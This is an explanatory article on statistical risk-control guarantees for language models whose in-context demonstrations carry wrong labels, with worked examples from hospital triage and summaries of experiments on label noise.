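# Provable risk control for in-context learning with corrupted or mislabelled demonstrations

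## Demonstrations, wrong labels and statistical guarantees

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model. Good examples usually help, but wrong ones can make the model less accurate than it would be with no examples. Provable risk control is a family of statistical methods that keep the average damage from wrong examples below a limit the user sets in advance, with a stated probability.

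Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, give the case of a hospital whose clinicians use a model to process patient notes. A busy nurse adds an example to the prompt and mistakenly marks a non-urgent patient as urgent. The system's designer may never notice, and the model's triage recommendations become less reliable for later patients. Such mistakes are common in triage. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California and estimated that triage had rated the patient too urgent in 28.9% of them and not urgent enough in 3.3%. Some of these ratings look wrong only in hindsight, because the estimate compares the initial rating with the care the patient later received. But a hospital that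 took its examples from its own records would copy ratings like these into its prompts.

### Demonstrations and the zero-shot baseline

A demonstration is an input paired with its label, and a prompt contains N of them as examples of the task. In a news task that Wynn and colleagues use, the prompt starts with an instruction listing four possible topics, followed by pairs of article descriptions and topics, and then a new description for the model to classify. Without the pairs, the model answers zero-shot, relying only on its training and the instruction.

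Wynn and colleagues treat that zero-shot answer as the baseline for safe behaviour because developers test models at length in this condition before release, whereas nobody has tested what a user will paste in later. The baseline is only as good as the model, though, so a guarantee of staying close to it is of little use when the model performs poorly without examples. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked several models to separate urgent from non-urgent patients in 1,057 conversations from Korean emergency departments. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the nurses' rating 73.8% of the time and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash 26.9% of the time.

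### How demonstrations go wrong

A corrupted demonstration has a wrong label or wrong content, by accident or by design. The label-flip rate, η, is the share of examples in a set that have wrong labels. Two sets with the same η can mislead a model in different ways, because the effect also depends on which examples are mislabelled.

Random mislabelling produces errors that don't depend on the input. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) uses an extreme version in which every label is picked at random. With K equally likely classes, η is then 1 − 1/K, so on average half the labels are wrong in a two-class task and five in six are wrong in a six-class task. These demonstrations still show the model the format and the possible answers, but not which answer goes with which input.

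Human labelling errors are seldom spread so evenly. People mix up neighbouring classes, so the wrong label looks plausible to a proofreader. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an example from a set of science questions, in which the passage explains that cells form tissues and tissues form organs. The right answer is "cells", but the corrupted demonstration has "tissues". In triage, the equivalent would be confusing a routine appointment with a review within two days.

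Label errors can also be systematic. When Lee and colleagues had emergency physicians recheck 50 of the nurses' ratings, the physicians disagreed with four, all of which the nurses had rated too low. In the Californian data most errors went in the opposite direction, so a hospital cannot infer the direction of its own errors from another study. In the extreme case, a systematic error is a fixed rule for changing labels. Halawi and colleagues' "permuted labels" apply such a rule throughout a prompt, so that every vegetable might become a "sport" and every sport an "animal". Every label is wrong, so η is 1, but the labels are consistent and the prompt demonstrates a coherent false rule. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, lost nearly twice as much accuracy with permuted labels as with random ones.

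A deliberate attacker has more freedom than any of these processes allow. The attacker can choose which demonstrations to alter, try several alterations, and keep the most harmful one, so a low η gives little assurance. Wynn and colleagues list malicious intent among the causes of bad context, but concede that their method gives no strong guarantee for specific worst-case prompts.

The error in a demonstration can also be outside the label. A biased clinician may leave out details of a patient's history but label the remainder correctly. Halawi and colleagues mention an inexperienced programmer who prompts a coding model with insecure code and gets more insecure code back.

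The label-flip rate η is the share of labels that are wrong, and the corrupted share π is the share of prompts that carry corrupted demonstrations. The two can differ widely. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a pool of 40 patient messages for use as demonstrations, chose cases where the model was confident, and then reviewed the labels by hand. They corrected 6 of the 40 labels before using them, so η was 0.15 in the uncorrected pool. If they had instead drawn demonstrations at random from that pool, about 49% of prompts with four demonstrations and about 90% of prompts with twelve would have contained at least one wrong label.

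Wynn and colleagues' main experiments use an unusual combination of π and η. In half of their prompts every demonstration is right, and in the other half they permute the labels, so π is 0.5 and η within a corrupted prompt is 1. They leave to future work prompts that combine helpful and harmful material, such as the nurse's, which has one bad example among several good ones.

### Reading the guarantee

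*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a loss, which is a score for a single case, from a risk, which is a property of the whole population of cases, most often the average loss. The user picks the loss, and it can reflect how serious an error is. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan has a loss of 0.1.

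Excess loss measures the effect of demonstrations as the loss of the answer given with them minus the loss of the zero-shot answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the excess loss is +1 when the demonstrations change a right answer to a wrong one, −1 when they change a wrong answer to a right one, and 0 otherwise. If 80 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 50 change from wrong to right, the average excess loss is 0.03, which means accuracy falls by three percentage points.

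To control this number one needs something to adjust. In Wynn and colleagues' system it is a threshold, λ. The model may take its answer from an intermediate layer of the network instead of the last one (an "early exit") once that layer's confidence reaches λ, and if no layer gets there it falls back on the zero-shot answer. Each value of λ has its own risk, R(λ). Nobody can observe R(λ) directly, because it is an average over prompts that have mostly not arrived yet. So the user sets aside a calibration set, n labelled prompts held out from use, and chooses a threshold λ̂ from what happens on those. The guarantee is

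P( R(λ̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

or in words: *with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most ε*.

"With probability" refers only to the draw of the calibration set, so δ bounds the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the tolerance, not the chance that a given patient gets a bad answer. A different draw would have led to a different λ̂, and an unlucky draw makes a bad threshold look good. If a hundred hospitals with the same kind of patients, model and habits each collect their own calibration set and run the procedure with δ = 0.1, on average no more than ten will choose a threshold that breaks the tolerance. A hospital cannot tell from its calibration data whether its own threshold does.

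The words "at least" allow for a failure rate below δ, sometimes much lower, when the procedure is cautious. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value of δ, as do Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) in *Learn then Test*.

"The risk" is the excess loss at the chosen threshold, averaged over the population of prompts. Because the risk is an average, the guarantee is weakest for individual prompts. If a tenth of prompts carry corrupted demonstrations and accuracy on those falls by 50 points, while the rest have zero excess loss on average, the risk is 0.05, which still meets a user's tolerance of 0.05.

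Finally, the ε in "at most ε" is the tolerance, the largest risk the user accepts. With the loss above, ε = 0.05 means accuracy no more than five percentage points below zero-shot. The user has to fix both ε and δ beforehand, and for some combinations no threshold passes, so Learn then Test returns none.

Statisticians call such guarantees distribution-free. The inequality holds without assuming a bell curve or a model of how nurses make mistakes, even if the network's confidence scores are poor. It also holds for a finite n, not just in the limit as n grows to infinity. Poor confidence scores do make the procedure less useful, because it then produces a more cautious threshold or none at all.

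"Distribution-free" guarantees still assume that the calibration prompts and the later prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. Bates and colleagues point out that the data used to train the model can come from anywhere. Zollo and colleagues give an example of a mismatch between calibration and later prompts, in which a hospital has labelled notes from another hospital but will use the model on its own recent notes, with a different seasonal balance of flu and heat exhaustion.

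With in-context learning, calibration and test data must match in their whole prompts, including the demonstrations, and not only in their patients. The share of incorrect prompts must therefore match too. Wynn and colleagues tried mixes with from 5% to 90% incorrect prompts, and the risk stayed within tolerance throughout, but each time they drew the calibration and test prompts from the same mix. A hospital has no guarantee if it calibrates on 5% incorrect prompts and later meets 90%, or if an attacker starts corrupting prompts after calibration.

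### Two sets of examples

Both the demonstrations and the calibration set consist of labelled examples, and it is easy to confuse them.

| | N demonstrations | n calibration prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside a single prompt | In a held-out collection; each item is a full prompt with its own N demonstrations |
| Use | The language model reads them before it answers | The user runs the model on them to choose the threshold |
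| Labels | May be wrong | The demonstrations may be wrong, but the reference answer to the final question must be right |
| Effect of a larger number | Changes the model's answers, for better or worse | Makes the estimate of the risk more precise |

A calibration set of 1,000 prompts with eight demonstrations each has 9,000 labels. The 8,000 labels in the demonstrations should be wrong about as often, and in the same way, as they will be in use, so they should not be cleaned up. The other 1,000 are used to compute the losses, so an error in one of them corrupts the measurement, and such errors can easily occur. Zhou and Li built an evaluation set of 300 messages, separate from their 40 demonstrations, and changed 114 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels for it when they reviewed them. A hospital that calibrated against the unreviewed labels would have measured its model's agreement with Claude Sonnet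 4.5 instead of its accuracy.

### Where the method comes from

The statistical idea dates to the 1940s, when statisticians developed tolerance regions, which are sets that contain a chosen fraction of a population with high probability. In the late 1990s, Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began work on conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended the guarantee from the rate at which the set misses the right answer to any loss that shrinks as the set grows. Later that year, *Learn then Test* treated each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, so the risk no longer had to move in one direction as the threshold changed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) returned to losses that move in one direction and offered a simple rule with a weaker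 guarantee. The rule keeps the risk within tolerance on average over calibration draws, but sets no limit δ on the chance that the risk exceeds tolerance for a particular draw. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the rule to losses that rise and fall.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) brought risk control to language models, using Learn then Test to decide when a model could stop at an early layer. The aim was speed, so the method bounded how far the early answer could differ from the full model's. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) took the same approach to image classification, segmentation and image generation, while Zollo and colleagues applied risk control to the choice among candidate prompts. Wynn and colleagues also used early exits, but they measured against the zero-shot answer because the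 full model's answer is suspect when the demonstrations are wrong.

Notation varies across these papers. Many use α for the tolerance. Schuster and colleagues use δ for the tolerance and ε for the failure probability, the reverse of the usage above, and *Learn then Test* uses N for the number of candidate thresholds.

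## Measuring how wrong labels change a model's answers

To measure the harm from wrong labels, a tester gives a model the same test items with no demonstrations, with N correct demonstrations, and with the same N demonstrations after changing some of their labels. The tester then repeats the last condition with several fractions of the labels changed and several values of N.

The gap in performance between corrupted and correct demonstrations measures the harm from the labelling errors. The gap between corrupted demonstrations and none is the excess loss, which a guarantee limits. The two can differ a lot. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, had Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, choose between dog, cat, bird and fish from short descriptions. It was right 95% of the time zero-shot, 78% with eight correct demonstrations and 73% with eight randomly labelled ones. Accuracy with random labels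 was five points lower than with correct labels but 22 points lower than zero-shot, so most of the harm came from having demonstrations at all.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 33 datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. They tried every combination of label accuracy (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% correct) and number of demonstrations (between 4 and 32). Extra demonstrations lowered accuracy when at most a quarter of the labels were correct. With three quarters correct, they raised accuracy for most of the models, though the gains mostly levelled off after eight demonstrations. So a user with a badly mislabelled pool cannot make up for the errors by adding more examples from it.

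Answers that the scoring program cannot read can distort the comparison. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) left them out. On AG News, a news-topic task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unreadable answers to 12.9% of the zero-shot prompts and was right on 76.0% of the rest. Counting the unreadable answers as errors would lower the zero-shot baseline to 66.2% and could make demonstrations look up to ten points less harmful.

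Answers can also change by chance, because many models sample their output and may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked every question 20 times in each condition. They compared answers from the unchanged prompt with one another to estimate how much change sampling alone would produce, and subtracted that from the change they measured.

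Error bars are easy to get wrong too, because a model that confuses two classes does so on many items. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested this by giving real differences a random sign for each class, so that the true average effect was zero. Confidence intervals that treated the items as independent still excluded zero 38 to 46% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Resampling whole classes brought the rate below 9%.

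### The dispute over random labels

For some years researchers disagreed about how much the labels in demonstrations matter. In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that random labels barely lowered accuracy, which suggested that models mainly pick up the format and the list of possible answers. The same year, Yoo and colleagues found that the link between inputs and labels does matter under some conditions. In 2023 Wei and colleagues switched the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". According to Krishna Kumar's summary, models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt the switched labels, but smaller ones could not.

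These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments corrupted labels in different ways. Random labels don't follow a consistent false rule, so a model that learned the task in training can still use what it learned. Switched labels all follow the same false rule, which fits the larger drop in accuracy that Halawi and colleagues saw with permuted labels. Wang and colleagues' finding that shuffled labels had about the same effect as a set with half the labels correct also fits this explanation. But they also found that accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels, which they point out contradicts Min and colleagues, whose protocol they followed.

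The choice of task matters at least as much. Krishna Kumar tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight tasks, each with an instruction that named the possible labels. Accuracy averaged 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct demonstrations and 52.8% with eight inverted demonstrations, in which a fixed rule swapped every label for another.

| Dataset and task | Zero-shot | Eight correct | Eight inverted | Inverted minus zero-shot |
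|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | −44.0 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | −43.0 |
| AG News, news topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | −32.1 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% | −24.5 |
| ETHOS, hate speech | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% | −12.7 |
| SNLI, logical inference | 60.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% | −6.3 |
| MNLI, logical inference | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | −2.0 |
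| QQP, paraphrased questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | +31.0 |

The effect of inverting every label varies so much between tasks that testing only one kind would be misleading. It lowered accuracy by two to six points on the two inference tasks and by more than 40 on film reviews. On QQP, accuracy was 31 points higher with inverted demonstrations than with none. Zero-shot answers there were worse than random guessing, and Krishna Kumar suggests that when a model's prior tendency on a task is this weak, even inverted demonstrations carry some useful information about the task. That information can't have been the false rule, since only 28.4% of the answers matched the inverted labels. On MRPC, even correct demonstrations did harm.

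Wynn and colleagues' main experiments use correct demonstrations in half the prompts and inverted ones in the other half. With that mix, the average excess loss over these eight tasks would be about 0.035, which is modest even though half the prompts lose nearly 17 points.

### Whether models learn the false rule

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of up to 12 billion parameters cannot learn inverted labels from a few demonstrations. The study's key measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for a model of any size, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

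The share of answers that matched the inverted labels is more informative. On SST-2 it rose from under 10% zero-shot to 52.6% with eight inverted demonstrations, which left the model split almost evenly between the true rule and the false one. Wang and colleagues scored answers against the flipped labels and found that all their models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, which they describe as learning. The near-even split and the learning can both be true, because a model that starts below 10% can gain 40 points and still do no better than chance. Measuring harm, though, requires scoring against the true labels.

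DeepSeek-R1, a larger open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, came much closer to adopting the false rule. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested it on 100 items, using 32 demonstrations from SST-2, 16 for each label.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 406.5 |
| 25% | 94% | 768.6 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542.4 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,411.7 |
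| 100% | 6% | 1,184.3 |

The first drop in accuracy, from 98% to 94%, could be due to chance, since the test had only 100 items. When 50% of the labels are wrong, the demonstrations support neither rule over the other, so the model's prior probably accounts for most of the remaining accuracy. When all the labels were wrong, nearly all the answers followed the inverted rule.

Longer reasoning gave little protection. The reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong, where a simple swap of the labels could not explain the minority that were right. In one case the model's reasoning ended with the rule that a sentence was positive if it contained an even number of e's. Reasoning length might still help flag wrong labels, since even when every label was wrong, the reasoning was almost three times as long as with clean labels.

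It's hard to say how much of this counts as harm. The prompts had no instruction, only inputs and outputs, so a user who labelled every cheerful sentence "Negative" may have meant it. There was also no zero-shot run, which would hardly have been possible because the model needed the demonstrations to know what the task was. The experiment therefore measures the loss caused by the wrong labels, but not the excess loss over zero-shot. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B is in the direction Wei and colleagues found, but it can't be attributed to size alone, because DeepSeek-R1 also had four times as many demonstrations, wrote out its reasoning, and had no instruction telling it what the labels meant.

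### Errors that point to the same wrong answer

Bodner's November 2026 experiments separate the type of error from its rate. They use typed decision models, which are commercial text classifiers that assign a probability to each possible answer the user supplies with the text. Bodner tried 60 techniques on one of these models, TypeSafe's Jev 1.13, then retested the main ones on 12 datasets with a total of eight decision models and a general chat model.

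For the noise test, Bodner took a pool with 100 labelled examples per class and changed some of the labels. Uniform errors replaced the right label with a random other class. Confusable errors replaced it with one of the three most similar classes, which is closer to how people mislabel things. For each test item, a search program then picked up to 20 of the most similar examples from the pool as demonstrations. The table shows the results for Jev in accuracy points.

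| Wrong labels in the pool | Uniform: cost against a clean pool | Uniform: change from zero-shot | Confusable: cost against a clean pool | Confusable: change from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | +8.5 | 1.8 | +8.1 |
| 30% | 3.9 | +3.8 | 7.0 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 10.2 | −0.3 | 19.3 | −9.4 |

The 30% row covers requests to an assistant, legal clauses and the choice of a software tool. The other rows leave out the legal clauses, so the 30% row is not strictly comparable with them.

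At 30%, confusable errors reduce accuracy nearly twice as much as uniform ones. They removed almost all of the 7.7 points that clean demonstrations had added, and the remaining 0.7 points could be chance. The excess loss at that point is about zero, so a promise of accuracy close to zero-shot would still be kept even though users would lose the improvement they had been counting on.

With 10% of the labels in the demonstration pool wrong, Jev's accuracy stayed about eight points above zero-shot, even though a prompt with 20 demonstrations from such a pool has an 88% chance of containing at least one wrong label. The corrupted share π is therefore a poor predictor of harm unless one also knows how many labels in each prompt are wrong, and in what way.

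Six other decision models were more fragile. Confusable errors in 30% of the labels lowered their accuracy by 12.6 points on average, with losses ranging from 4.4 points for Perplexity's Decider to 29.0 for Liquid's d1-ultra. Four of the six scored between 7.5 and 27.9 points below their own zero-shot accuracy. The losses were slightly larger on four new datasets that Bodner built and kept private, so exposure to the benchmarks in training is unlikely to explain them.

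Auditing a random tenth of the pool recovered only 0.7 points on Jev. A small gain is expected, because when 30 of every 100 labels are wrong, the audit corrects only about three.

Bodner ran a separate experiment to investigate why wrong labels reduce accuracy. It used 1,057 items whose prompts showed exactly three demonstrations of the right class, and changed one, two or all three of them. Jev's accuracy was 95.3% before the changes.

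| Demonstrations changed | Deleted | Relabelled to different wrong classes | All relabelled to one wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 91.1% | – |
| 2 | 89.8% | 80.3% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 48.3% | 28.1% |

Removing all three correct demonstrations lowered accuracy by 19.4 points. Keeping them but giving them wrong labels lowered it by another 27.6 points, and using the same wrong class for all of them lowered it by 20.2 more. The same number of errors can therefore leave a model right about half the time or about a quarter of the time, depending on whether the wrong labels agree. Bodner recommends dropping a doubtful example instead of keeping its label. These losses are much bigger than those from the noisy pool because the experiment deliberately removes the correct evidence, so a hospital should not expect them from ordinary labelling mistakes.

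Aiming the errors at one rival also caused an extra loss in all six other decision models on public data, but the loss was smaller, at 2.8 to 10.1 points compared with 13.8 for Jev on the same datasets. The extra loss also depends on where the examples sit in the prompt. For Jev, it was about twice as large when the examples were inside the option descriptions as when they were in a separate block, while for two of the other models it was larger with the separate block. The effect of wrong labels can also differ between versions of a model, as Jev 1.14 lost 3.7 points more to them than Jev 1.13 did on the same items.

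Bodner has no explanation for the results of one model, Perplexity's Decider Flash. It classified 93% of the legal clauses correctly zero-shot, but only 39% with correctly labelled demonstrations and 40% with a noisy pool. When Bodner deliberately relabelled the demonstrations, accuracy rose back to between 86 and 94%. Without the correct-label condition, a tester would have blamed the noise for a drop that also occurred with correct labels.

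Liu's study covers the extreme case, in which every demonstration has the same label and that label is wrong for the test item. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose between "dog" and "cat" after eight such demonstrations. Their accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. In a version with four animals, three models fell to 0%, compared with 45 to 73% with random labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 42% when seven of the eight labels were the same to 0% when all eight were. One corrective demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

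Liu attributes the collapse to which labels appear in the demonstrations, not to whether they are correct. When the demonstrations had a mix of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In one model given one-sided demonstrations, the right answer could still be read from the middle layers. If Liu is right, a prompt can cause this kind of collapse even when η = 0. For example, a program that searches for similar examples may return eight correctly labelled ones from the same class, and a check for labelling errors would not detect the problem.

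Liu scored only the class that was missing from the demonstrations. With two equally common classes, overall accuracy would fall only to about 50%, because the model would get every item of the other class right. The test sets were small, sometimes with ten items per class, and the main results come from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used with its normal chat format, had a gap of only 18 points.

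### Prior plus evidence

Bodner fitted a simple formula to Jev's answers that helps to explain why errors pointing the same way are so harmful. Each class c gets a score:

score(c) = a · log p₀(c) + β · log( f + Σ exp( τ(sⱼ − 1) ) )

The first term is the prior, where p₀(c) is the probability that the model gives class c zero-shot. The second is the evidence, a sum over the demonstrations labelled c, where sⱼ is the similarity between demonstration j and the test item. The class with the highest score is selected. The fitted values are a = 0.37, β = 1.92, τ = 13.9 and f = 0.0225. With this τ, a demonstration identical to the test item has a weight of 1, one with similarity 0.9 has 0.25, and one with similarity 0.8 has 0.06. The small floor f means a class can still be selected when no demonstration carries its label.

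Suppose the model's zero-shot probabilities are 90% for the right class and 5% for each of two wrong classes, and the prompt has three correct demonstrations with similarity 0.9. If two of them are relabelled to different wrong classes, each class has one demonstration, so the evidence is tied and the model still chooses the right class because of its prior. If both are relabelled to the same wrong class, that class's evidence score is 1.25 higher than the right class's. The prior favours the right class by only 1.07, so the model chooses the wrong one.

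The formula also implies that a weak prior is easier to overturn. This agrees with the noisy-pool test, where, with 30% confusable errors, Jev lost 15.5 points on items with a zero-shot confidence between 0.5 and 0.8 and 5.3 points on items above 0.8. The formula doesn't explain the QQP result, where inverted labels improved the answers.

The formula gives only rough forecasts. Bodner fitted it to 40,340 responses from early runs and applied it unchanged to later ones. With three wrong labels, it predicted 48.2% accuracy, and the observed figure was 54.1%. Errors on individual datasets were larger, at 14 to 30 points, but happened to cancel out. The formula also predicted only about half of the extra drop in accuracy when the wrong labels all favoured the same rival answer (6.7 points predicted, 13.2 observed). Jev apparently gives accumulated evidence more weight than the formula does.

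### Newer models and hidden flips

None of the studies cited here tests mislabelled demonstrations on the flagship general-purpose models of late 2026. The closest is Bodner's test of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chat model on choosing a software tool. Clean demonstrations raised its accuracy by 12.2 points, and a 30% rate of confusable errors erased 11.7 points of that gain. The result comes from only one dataset, but it gives no reason to think that newer models have become unaffected by wrong labels.

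*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tests prompts that contain wrong answers to the question being asked, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. On 43 spatial-reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user. For three small open models, the drop grew from 10 to 42% after one earlier mistake to 24 to 62% after five.

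Nam and colleagues also found that a model's initial accuracy on a question poorly predicted whether it would resist the wrong answer. This seems at odds with Jev, whose confident answers held up better. One possible reason is that a wrong answer to the same question is as similar as evidence can be, so a strong prior counts for less against it. A mislabelled demonstration is normally about a different case, so the losses in *Pigeonholing* probably overstate its effect.

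Zhang and colleagues used text irrelevant to the question, mostly strings of made-up words. For each question i, they computed Δᵢ, the accuracy with the added text minus the accuracy without it. The average of Δᵢ is the change in overall accuracy that a benchmark would report. They also measured instability, the average of |Δᵢ|, and worst-tail degradation, the average fall in accuracy among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

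GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and 26.2 points on the worst tenth. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points overall on graduate-level science questions and 53.2 points on the worst tenth. The overall changes are small because accuracy rises on other questions, for no obvious reason, and these gains offset the losses. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

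An average excess loss can hide flips that cancel each other out, so a tester should report how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right, along with the net change. The vulnerable questions differ from model to model, so a tester can't identify them once and monitor the same set in every model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question gave some indication of how much its accuracy would change, but almost none of whether it would rise or fall.

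## Deciding what the guarantee should promise

Gains and losses can cancel out, so a user has to decide which number to limit before choosing a threshold. The user needs a baseline to compare answers with and a loss to score each comparison. The user also has to decide whether to limit the average loss or the worst cases, and whether the limit covers all prompts together or each group separately.

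### The baseline

With the zero-shot answer as the baseline, Wynn and colleagues write the excess loss at threshold λ, for a question x with demonstrations c and right answer y, as

ℓ_c(λ) = ℓ(ȳ_λ(x, c), y) − ℓ(ŷ(x), y),

where ȳ_λ(x, c) is the system's answer with the demonstrations and ŷ(x) is the same model's answer without them. On a right-or-wrong task, the excess loss has three possible values.

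| Zero-shot answer | Answer with demonstrations | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

Earlier work on early exits used a different baseline, the full model's answer to the same prompt. Schuster and colleagues offer two versions of this guarantee. "Textual consistency" limits how far the early answer differs from the full model's, and "risk consistency" limits how much worse it scores against a reference answer. The first is easier to calibrate because it needs no reference answers. Both suit a user who trusts the full model and only wants it to run faster.

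Neither version can detect harm done by the prompt, because the early and final answers both come from the same prompt. Suppose a model is right zero-shot, but wrong demonstrations lead its middle and last layers to the same wrong answer. The loss against the full model is then 0, while the excess loss over zero-shot is +1. If only the last layer is wrong, textual consistency penalizes the early answer even though it is correct.

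Jazbec and colleagues also measure against the full model, and assume that accuracy improves on average from one exit to the next. This assumption generally held for the image classifiers they tested. It fails when demonstrations are wrong and the model overthinks, because accuracy then peaks at a middle layer and falls in later layers.

A guarantee defined relative to zero-shot performance is weak when the model performs poorly without examples. On the paraphrased questions in Krishna Kumar's tests, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow accuracy as low as 35.6%, less than half of what the model achieved with eight correct demonstrations.

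An absolute limit avoids this problem. The user might require that at most 10% of answers be wrong, regardless of how well the model does zero-shot. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of this kind for models that may decline to answer when uncertain. The limit applies only to the questions a model answers, so a model can meet it by answering very few, and on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B answered none.

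A guarantee relative to the zero-shot baseline can always be met, because a system that ignores every demonstration has zero excess loss. An absolute limit on loss may be out of reach for a given model. It makes sense to measure zero-shot accuracy first and use the relative guarantee only if that accuracy, minus ε, would be acceptable.

### Signed or clipped loss

The signed loss counts a corrected answer as −1, so improvements can offset damage in the average. The clipped loss, max{0, ℓ_c}, replaces that −1 with 0. On a right-or-wrong task, the average clipped loss is the share of all answers that the demonstrations change from right to wrong.

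Researchers who study software updates call this share the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it as the fraction of cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) constrains this rate when teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions, and calibrates a threshold on held-out data to protect answers that were already correct.

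The moral case for clipping is the medical principle "first, do no harm". Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) apply it in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* to software that makes a human expert choose from a shortlist of possible answers. The shortlist can raise average accuracy and still harm someone, if it omits the right answer and the expert would have found it alone. Their measure of harm has the same form as the clipped loss, and they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy in data from two studies with human participants.

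Harm of this kind is hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same expert deciding the same case with and without help. Straitouri and colleagues therefore need an assumption about how experts behave, and the version that identifies the harm exactly cannot be verified. The harm is easier to measure in a language model because a tester can run the model on the same question with and without demonstrations.

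Clipping can show harm where there is none if the model samples its answers. For example, if a model answers every question correctly 80% of the time with or without demonstrations, the demonstrations have no effect and the average signed loss is zero. But in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases the zero-shot run will be right and the run with demonstrations wrong, so the average clipped loss is 0.16. A guarantee on the clipped loss therefore makes sense only when answers are repeatable, or when the tester averages over many runs before clipping. Wynn and colleagues' classification system always takes the most probable answer, so it doesn't have this problem.

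The argument for the signed loss is that corrected answers matter too. Wynn and colleagues object that clipping treats a system that beats zero-shot as if it had only equalled it. Clipping therefore leads to a more cautious threshold, which gives up some of the benefit of good demonstrations. Schuster and colleagues clipped the loss because their statistical test required losses between 0 and 1. Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss instead, so users can now choose between the clipped and signed losses based on what they want to promise.

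Both versions can use a finer loss than right or wrong. In triage, a hospital might assign a loss of 1 to underrating a patient's urgency and 0.2 to overrating it. If demonstrations change an answer that overrates urgency to one that underrates it, the excess loss is 0.8. Right-or-wrong scoring would give an excess loss of 0, because both answers are wrong.

### An example with half the prompts corrupted

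Suppose half of a hospital's prompts contain corrupted demonstrations, so π = 0.5. On clean prompts, the demonstrations correct 12% of answers and spoil 2%. On corrupted prompts, they correct 3% and spoil 9%. These are true population rates, not estimates from a calibration set, so there is no sampling error yet. For every 1,000 prompts, the results are as follows.

| | Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts | All prompts |
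|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Signed risk | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Clipped risk | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.055 |

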